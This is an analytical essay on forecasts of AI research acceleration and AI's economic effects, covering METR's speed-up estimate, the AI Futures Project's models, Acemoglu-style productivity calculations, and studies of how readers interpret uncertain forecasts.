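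| Overall speed-up | Where it comes from | Due to AI, at 80% | Due to AI, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.3 | Low value that would not surprise METR | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | Main benchmark estimate | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | High value that would not surprise METR | 2.60 | 2.00 |

In the August simulations, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a probability of less than 4%. Only three of the ten results reach that level. The forecast clearly missed if METR's central estimate is right, but it may not have if the true value is nearer the low end of METR's range.

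Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would take more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because experiments also limit research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

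Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project were also surprised. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores, which outsiders had not seen, rule out that reading.

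Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This makes scoring awkward, because the AI Futures Project published its inputs and code, while the outcome that seems to refute its forecast rests on data that few people outside Anthropic have seen.

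### Six new routes to a date

In November the authors described several ways to use the new evidence to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One used the existing model but kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and the others were simpler.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) | The model's equations are sound |
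| Research taste, extended at the recent rate | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Speed-up of research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | An assumption about how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own classification |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration |
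| Employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 | Steady exponential growth in self-reports |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because the runs it keeps are unusual. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulated runs reach 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September. Filtering is the right way to update if the equations are correct and only the inputs were off. If an equation was wrong, the remaining runs reached the right number for the wrong reasons, and their dates mean little.

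Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 pushed the dates later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the part above 1 grew to 3.5 times its size, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most runs that met only the November condition had grown even faster.

The six methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That spread should not be read as a probability range, because all six rely on data about one company. The METR report was the largest single source, so an error in it would shift most of the dates together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now treat the fastest outcome as the baseline, and thinks many of the changes in view should have come months earlier.

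### Which assumption failed

The November view on dates falls within the ranges published earlier. In the model, the superhuman researcher comes after the automated coder, so a researcher in 2027 implies a coder by then too. In August, Kokotajlo had given that outcome slightly better than even odds, and the other two authors had given it between 10% and 50%. But the published range for the speed-up, an intermediate quantity that few readers would have looked at, was too narrow.

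Lifland and colleagues considered changed inputs and changed equations as explanations for the model's error, and called their analysis highly preliminary. One of their calculations suggests that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently added more to research speed than the model allowed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links and reaches a similar view.

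He thinks the link from AI capability to research labour is much stronger than he had assumed, and the link from labour to total research effort is only slightly stronger. A doubling of the pace of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain, but a shortage could still slow progress later. The link from effort to better AI also looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent gain came from progress being easier than before. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one link. His own expectations shifted strongly towards earlier automation of research and only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

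When the project rebuilt the model in 2025, its forecast dates moved later. The largest single cause was a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can replace human coders. The change answered a fair criticism, because the old equations implied that AI was already providing an implausibly large speed-up. The lower estimate may have been right for 2025 but still left the model unable to represent a rise as steep as the one METR reports for 2026.

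On a generous reading, the forecasters had named the assumption in advance. They had published the present uplift and its rate of growth, identified both as important inputs, and listed factors outside the model. Halstead noted in August that preliminary tests showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, evidence the forecasting model did not use. He also noted that the forecasting model's data series dated from the previous December and that progress in 2026 might exceed the trend. But he allowed for unknown problems that would push dates later, and on balance his adjustments lowered the estimated probability of an automated coder by 2030. A list of possible errors is useful for diagnosis afterwards, but much less useful in advance without an indication of which error would matter most.

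### The comparison nobody has run

Superforecasters without a published model gave the lowest forecasts, while the people who published the most detailed models gave some of the highest and came closest for 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that publishing a model improves accuracy, because the model builders work on AI full time and expected fast progress before they built their models. They also answered different questions, about the speed of research or the date of an automated coder, while the panels forecast benchmark scores.

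Comparing the same people before and after they published is no better. Every input was public in August 2026, but the AI Futures Project gave a probability of less than 4% to the result METR reported in November. The group might have done worse without its model, or better by trusting Kokotajlo's earlier intuition that an automated coder was less than five years away, but nobody recorded what it would have forecast without the model.

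A proper test would randomly assign half of a pool of forecasters to write out and publish their assumptions with a sensitivity analysis, then score everyone on the same questions. An unexpectedly fast year would affect both halves, so comparing their scores would cancel much of the surprise, but not all of it. If writing out assumptions led people to take the recent trend more seriously, the publishing group would do better on every benchmark in a fast year and worse on every benchmark in a slow one. The organisers could easily mistake a lucky year for an effect of the method, so they would have to run the experiment over several years, including some when AI progress sped up and some when it slowed down.

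## Forecasts of economic effects

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy depends on what AI can do, how many firms use it and how much they gain from it. The economists Haskel and Corrado report published projections ranging from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) over a decade. Workers would end the decade about 1% more productive than otherwise under the lowest projection and about 41% more productive under the highest.

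The low figure comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His calculation has only four inputs, so it is easy to see how its explicit assumptions produce the forecast.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in April 2024, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy equals the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average fall in their cost. For example, if tasks that make up a tenth of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same resources. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes.

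Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

A task is exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Acemoglu's figure, 19.9% of GDP, comes from a study of what language models can do. He took the share worth automating, 23%, from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of installing a system with the wages it would save. The labour saving of 27% averages two experiments, in which AI raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14% and of people doing writing tasks by 40%. Cheaper labour reduces only the wage part of a task's cost, so he multiplies by labour's share, 57%:

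0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

The April 2024 draft of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2024), estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A month later Acemoglu lowered the ceiling to 0.66%, using the same formula with a labour share of 53.5%. He argued that even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

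### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and the labour share but changed the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Their gain is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. That is close to the 0.65 points a year that information technology added to American TFP growth in the late 1990s, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table below shows the ten-year gain when only one of Acemoglu's inputs changes.

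| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |

Changing the exposed share has the largest effect, tripling the estimate. Changing the share worth automating more than doubles it, and changing the labour saving raises it by about half. The three changes add a total of 2.6 points when made separately but 6.1 when made together, because the inputs are multiplied together, as the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises are.

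Much of the disagreement about exposure is over what counts as exposed. The 60% figure that Aghion and Bunel use comes from a study that classified work by the abilities it requires. A study that classified work task by task, as Acemoglu's source did, got 18.5% for advanced economies. The 60% is also not a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP exposed is similar. Better measurements of AI's performance would not settle which definition to use.

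A broader definition of exposure should probably come with a smaller saving per task. The 40% saving comes from experiments on programmers, writers and customer service staff, whose work is exposed under almost any definition. Applying it to three-fifths of the economy assumes that the other workers in that share would save as much.

Aghion and Bunel are more convincing about profitability. The 23% estimate is for computer vision at the costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The study that produced the estimate also projected that about 50% of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years if costs fell 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year.

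Aghion and Bunel also give a range, 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, by setting every input to the bottom or the top of its own range. They report a median of 0.68, but if each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the average result is 0.43 and only about one in eight results exceeds 0.68. Their central estimate therefore reflects a judgement that the higher inputs are more plausible, which readers can see because the ranges are published.

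They checked the result without the formula, by comparing AI with past technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it raises growth as much as the computer boom did in the United States, it will add 0.8 points. This method avoids the formula's four debatable inputs, but whether AI is comparable to those technologies is also debatable.

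*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses Acemoglu's framework. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. It projects a 1.5% productivity gain by 2035, also about twice his.

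These changes all leave the form of the calculation the same. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel make a similar point about their own estimate, which covers the production of goods and services but not AI's help in finding new ideas. Cheaper production raises output once, whereas faster discovery could raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel also warn that their estimate could be too high, because a few firms that dominate data and computing power could keep out competitors and slow growth. Changing the values of the four inputs cannot account for either possibility.

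### GATE and its settings

Acemoglu's formula takes AI's abilities as given, but economic growth pays for better AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a simulation that includes this feedback. Anyone can change the model's settings on a website.

In each simulated period, the economy spends some of its output on chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms. This spending raises effective compute, so AI can do more tasks. Output then rises, leaving more to invest. An imaginary planner chooses the spending to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

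The link from compute to automation depends on two settings. One is *T*, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task. The other is a version of the FLOP gap in Davidson's model, written Δ and counted in factors of ten between the start of further automation and *T*. If AI can already do a share *f*₀ of tasks, and the largest training run uses compute *C* between those two points, then:

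share automated = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*)/Δ)

Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks. This table shows the share it can do as compute approaches *T*.

| Largest training run | Gap of 100 times (Δ = 2) | Gap of 10,000 times (Δ = 4) | Gap of 100 million times (Δ = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of *T* | 10% | 33% | 66% |
| One-hundredth of *T* | 10% | 55% | 78% |
| One-tenth of *T* | 55% | 78% | 89% |
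| *T* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the gap is narrow, no further automation occurs in the economy until shortly before AI can do everything. An observer who saw AI doing 10% of tasks could not tell whether full automation was two or eight orders of magnitude away.

Another setting, ρ, controls how far tasks can stand in for one another. Take two equally important tasks and suppose AI multiplies the output of one tenfold. The usual formula for combining them is:

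total output = (½ × 10^ρ + ½ × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If the tasks are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), total output rises 5.5-fold. If they are fairly strong complements (ρ = −1), it rises only 1.8-fold, and if each unit of one task requires a unit of the other, it doesn't rise at all. Moving workers from the automated task to the other one would ease the bottleneck. GATE lets the user choose only between all displaced workers moving smoothly to other tasks and all of them leaving work permanently.

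Users can also change the returns to research, the cost of building computing capacity quickly, the physical limits on efficiency and the planner's patience. Presets use the median, 5th or 95th percentile of published estimates, and users can compare runs side by side. But Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of the central values, and that testing a range of values cannot fix flaws in the model's structure.

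The best-documented criticisms of GATE's growth results come from Epoch AI, its developer. The model leaves out AI's help with research outside AI, which may make its projected growth too slow. It also leaves out the data needed for training, so its projected automation may be too fast. It assumes a single planner coordinates all investment, whereas real AI companies compete, and it fixes the list of tasks, so people never gain new kinds of work. It is unclear from these criticisms whether the results are too high or too low overall.

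Epoch AI left out the wider research effect because, with many settings, including it would make growth accelerate towards infinity, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. AI 2027 kept a curve with the same property. Epoch AI's paper says the omitted effect has drawn some of the most interest from economists. It also notes that models of this kind often predict that growth levels off after full automation, and proposes adding the effect to test whether that prediction still holds.

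GATE has a limited option for modeling uncertainty. The planner starts with several theories about where automation will stop and discards those that events rule out, which tends to delay investment. But the true path in the simulation always leads to full automation, so a user who thinks AI will stall at half of all tasks can only approximate that view by setting *T* too high for the simulation to reach. The model also produces no prices, wages or interest rates, which Epoch AI says would allow earlier checks against real markets.

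### Official projections

Government forecasters usually publish a baseline, a single path for the economy that lawmakers can use as a common reference when estimating the cost of policies. Karger and colleagues report that in the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, total factor productivity grows by an average of 0.82% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 1.1% a year from 2044 to 2049. Readers can't tell from these two averages alone whether AI or something else explains the rise.

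The OECD states AI's contribution separately, estimating that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Readers know the measure, the period and the countries covered, so they can see that the figure isn't directly comparable with one for TFP. The measures are easy to confuse, since Acemoglu's estimate appears both as 0.07 points a year of TFP growth and as 0.12 points of labour productivity growth.

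In 2024, France's Artificial Intelligence Commission charted productivity without AI, with a temporary boost from automating production, and with that boost plus a permanent one from new ideas. Aghion and Bunel reproduce the charts. Readers can see from the shapes alone that AI's long-run effect on productivity depends on whether it helps with discovery.

Baseline forecasts can also make the future look more settled than it is. Karger and colleagues compared nine official and private forecasts of US GDP growth for 2025–29. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. The agreement among the eight central estimates gives little indication of how wrong they could all be.

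### Forecasts with AI's abilities held fixed

Karger and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether economists disagree about how capable AI will become or about how it will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy, then did so again under each of three assumptions about what AI could do by 2030.

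In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. All three scenarios require AI to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do, but they don't specify how widely people use it.

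On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47%, and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–49, and the typical 10th and 90th percentiles under rapid progress.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth under rapid progress | Range under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
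| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Morningstar gives the economists' median growth forecast under slow progress as 2%, which is 1.5 percentage points below their median under rapid progress. By 2050, growth at the rapid-scenario rate would make the economy 25% larger than the economists' overall forecast implies.

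Economists were apparently less sure about growth when they assumed rapid AI progress, since an economy with extremely capable AI has few precedents. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability distributions for growth in 2025–29. The 10th to 90th percentile range was 0.7% to 4.6% with no assumption about AI progress and 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress, which is about a third wider.

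Forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, allow a rough comparison between uncertainty about which scenario will occur and uncertainty within a scenario. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists the economists' median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate and 55.0% under rapid. Weighted by the economists' probabilities for each scenario, these medians have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the range is 45.5% to 61.0%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points if the distribution is normal. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even for someone who knew which scenario would occur.

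This comparison includes each economist's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between them. Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the experts' long-run forecasts and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI rather than how fast it will arrive. They present this as evidence against the view of Cunningham (2025), who tabulated published growth forecasts and argues that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic but disagree about what AI will be able to do.

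The scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030, which weakens the evidence for 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may still expect very different AI twenty years later, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics. The economists' forecasts for 2030 are a better test. Their range was also wider under rapid progress, which supports Karger and colleagues, but a wider range doesn't measure what share of the disagreement is about economics.

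The sample also limits the result. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. The survey took about eight hours on average, so people interested in the subject may have been more willing to complete it.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the survey's rapid scenario. Their published method lets readers check this estimate. They subtracted the rapid forecast of labor force participation, 55.0%, from the slow one, 59.2%, and applied the 4.2-point gap to an adult population of about 270 million, which gives 11 million. But participation also falls when people retire early, and fast AI progress might make early retirement more affordable. They also caution that worlds with slow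 and rapid progress would probably differ in other ways.

### Revenue, adoption and output so far

The economists' long-range forecasts cannot be checked for years, but some economic forecasts already can be. Todd compares several of the latter with events up to October 2026.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
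| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panel members) | 5.7% |
| Effect on total output and employment by now | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Revenue passed even the forecast in AI 2027. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. That may turn out too high, though he expects the actual figure to fall within his range.

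The last row is about totals, but some groups of workers may already be worse off. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other workers. An August 2026 update of that study put the shortfall at 19%. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

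### Does slow adoption explain the difference?

The same forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but forecast the overall economy accurately. One explanation is that economic effects depend on adoption, which increases more slowly than AI's abilities. Sarma and colleagues separate AI capability, deployment and the transformation of society for this reason. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often cited slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth despite capable AI. They compared AI with electrification and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity.

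If this were the whole explanation, forecasts of adoption should have been about right. Todd's record fits, since he missed on benchmarks but not on revenue, AI use at work or total output. The superforecasters' record fits less well, because their forecasts were too low for both revenue and benchmarks. Most panel members also underestimated the use of AI at work, which was over 40% higher than the 4% they expected.

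Total output is simply insensitive to errors of that size. Acemoglu's formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose the tasks done with AI's help make up the same share of GDP as of work, and that each saves 27% of its labour cost, with labour at 57% of the total:

- forecast use: 4% × 27% × 57% = 0.6% of output
- actual use: 5.7% × 27% × 57% = 0.9% of output

The forecasters' mistake about adoption amounts to less than 0.3% of output, spread over several years, so ordinary fluctuations in growth would hide it. Revenue is similarly small, since $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP and some of the customers are abroad. A forecaster could have been wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still have correctly predicted that it would make no visible difference to the economy.

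Separating capability from adoption therefore helps clarify what a forecaster believes, but it explains only part of the record. The correct forecasts about output don't show much skill either. Most forecasters predicted no large effect, as would someone who knew nothing about AI, so the result can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to ask the same people to forecast capability, adoption and output, and then to forecast output assuming particular levels of the first two. This could show whether their errors came from their forecasts of capability, their forecasts of adoption, or their beliefs about how these affect output.

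Outcomes so far are slight evidence in the dispute over Acemoglu's inputs. If the gains arrived evenly from the start of 2024, his figures would add about 0.2% to productivity by the end of 2026, and Aghion and Bunel's about 2%. An extra 2% would be hard to overlook, so the lack of any large effect is evidence against Aghion and Bunel's inputs if the gains arrive evenly, but much weaker evidence if they come late. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years after its invention to raise productivity, because factories first needed new layouts.

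## What readers take from numbers, ranges and scenarios

Publishing a range or a set of assumptions helps readers only if they understand it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they do by showing randomly assigned groups the same figure in different forms. Most of the experiments described here used inflation, unemployment or COVID-19, which readers know better than AI. None used a forecast of AI progress.

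### Fan charts before and after a miss

The Bank of England kept its fan charts after the Bernanke review, though it now bases them on past errors alone. Its staff have since helped to test how such charts affect readers. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 people with professional or academic experience of economics. About 80% of the public could pick out the most likely value in any format, so showing a range did not hide the central figure. Half of them could also read a probability correctly from a fan chart.

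When the chart showed only a line, more than three-quarters of the public gave a probability for a range of outcomes, although the chart contained no information about it. Half thought the line showed little uncertainty. The public made similar mistakes with dot plots, in which each dot is one forecaster's central estimate. The spread of the dots shows how much forecasters disagree, which can be much less than each forecaster's own uncertainty. For example, the AI Futures Project's three medians for the automated coder are much closer together than its forecasters' 90th percentiles.

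The main experiment had four stages. Participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy for the next three years and revised their forecasts as they learned more. The last column shows how many participants came within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast for the final year.

| Stage | What participants had just seen | Close to the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts | 65% |
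| 2 | The central bank's new forecast, as a line or a fan chart | 90% |
| 3 | The first year's inflation, which missed the forecast | 65% |
| 4 | The central bank's revised forecast | 84% |

The abstract reports 1,600 participants, but the description of the design lists 1,600 observations, with two rounds per person, so there may have been only about 800 people.

At the second stage, people who saw a fan chart ended up only 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw a line. But after a miss that moved inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, people who had seen a fan chart stayed closer to that forecast, by 0.05 points on average. The difference was 0.12 points after a large miss of this kind and 0.25 points after a large upward one. McMahon and colleagues describe the fan chart as insurance for the forecaster's credibility.

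The fan chart helped only in the worst cases. Across all the misses, including those that moved inflation towards the longer-term forecast, its advantage was about 0.01 points and not statistically significant. Nor was the advantage significant after the bank revised its forecast.

The simulated bank also had an exact model of its economy, so participants who kept trusting it after a miss were right to. AI forecasters have no such model. When METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic fell outside almost all of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the project's model may have been wrong. A reader who dismissed the miss because the chart came with a warning about errors would have ignored useful evidence.

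Fan charts also had a small effect on people's own ranges. When asked for bounds that would almost certainly contain the true value, 65–75% of participants gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation figures. A fan chart covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half, while one covering 70% had no clear effect at this stage. The published paper doesn't test scenarios.

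### Whether a range costs trust

Lifland hesitated to put a prominent warning on the 2025 timelines forecast because he feared readers would dismiss it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested a similar fear. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the central figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

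On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The study also included a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. Calling the figure "estimated" had no clear effect on either.

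These were facts about the present, and people might treat forecasts differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared how 2,309 British adults responded to an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths and to a forecast for the following week. It also tested a current COVID-19 statistic on 10,519 people in 12 countries. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with a number given alone. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small.

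| Experiment | Uncertainty given as | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experiments combined, van der Bles and colleagues | Range | −0.15 | No clear change |
| | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Twelve countries, Kerr and colleagues | Range | −0.11 | No clear change |
| | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Britain, current figures and forecasts, Kerr and colleagues | Range | No clear change | No clear change |
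| | Vague sentence | −0.25 | No clear change |

A range therefore does the forecaster little harm, but readers may not learn much from it. In the British experiment, the forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. People who saw the range thought the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591 did. In one of the earlier experiments, doubling or halving the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that participants had nothing to compare the width with. Width may matter more in AI forecasts that give dates, since most people can tell that a range of seventy years is wide.

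Other studies have produced conflicting findings on trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. They found no such effect in their own experiment with the same kind of forecast, but they asked about trust in the people who produced the number, not in scientists in general. An average can conceal opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

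### Uncertain advice and uncertain advisers

Trust ratings may not predict whose advice people follow. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The exception was a confident adviser who added "probably", which people disliked.

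Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran several studies in which people chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, people were at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, and sometimes significantly more likely.

This conflicts with the Bank of England experiment, where people moved slightly closer to a forecast when it came without a range. But Gaertig and Simmons counted how often people adopted the advice, while McMahon and colleagues measured how close people's own numbers came to it. Someone can accept a forecast as the better one and still move a little away from its centre when the chart shows other values are possible. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust, so the evidence that a range makes a forecaster more persuasive is weaker than the evidence that it does little harm.

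Forecasters who write "nobody knows when this will happen" risk the reaction that "not sure" provoked, but they can probably avoid it by giving 10th and 90th percentile dates, even if the two dates are decades apart.

### Words, numbers and where to put them

Many reports on AI describe probabilities in words, and readers disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem with a table that defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90% and "likely" as at least 66%. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' answers matched the table poorly, and letting them consult it helped only slightly. They underestimated high probabilities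 and overestimated low ones.

Budescu and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages on how readers interpret probability words such as "likely". Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found the same for the scale that American intelligence analysts use. They divided 924 people between four formats. One put the numbers in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another put them in a table that readers could click on, a third put them in a note that appeared when readers pointed at the word, and the last gave no numbers. Interpretations agreed with the official scale 66% of the time when the numbers were in the text, compared with 32% when readers had none. The table and the pop-up note made little difference. This is discouraging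 for forecasters who explain their terms and assumptions on a linked page, because most readers did not click even once to see the numbers.

Institutions also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales. NATO's "likely" means 60–90%, while the climate panel's extends to 100%. A 58% chance is "likely" on the American analysts' scale but not on NATO's. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, below the climate panel's minimum for that term.

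When experts give no number, listeners may infer one from how worried the experts seem. Issues in Science and Technology describes a survey from October 2005, before a meeting about avian flu. Researchers asked specialists in public health and in technology for the chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health specialists said around 10%. The technology specialists gave higher figures, probably because they had inferred a high probability from the others' concern. But a 10% chance was enough to justify that concern, because the experts expected about 15% of those infected to die. People who hear AI researchers sound alarmed may likewise overestimate the probability the researchers have in mind.

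### Exact figures as a sign of confidence

People also take precise numbers as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer. Participants thought people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" were more confident than those who said "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience, and preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could exploit this tendency.

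Trusting precise estimates more is often sensible, because someone who says "2,611 miles" has probably looked it up. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that the estimators' own confidence ratings did not.

A computer simulation prints the same number of digits whether its inputs are measurements or guesses, so the precision of its output doesn't show how much its authors know. The AI Futures Model can forecast the arrival of the automated coder to the month, although its authors could not agree on the year. Readers who don't know how such models work can reasonably assume from everyday experience that anyone who names a month knows a lot.

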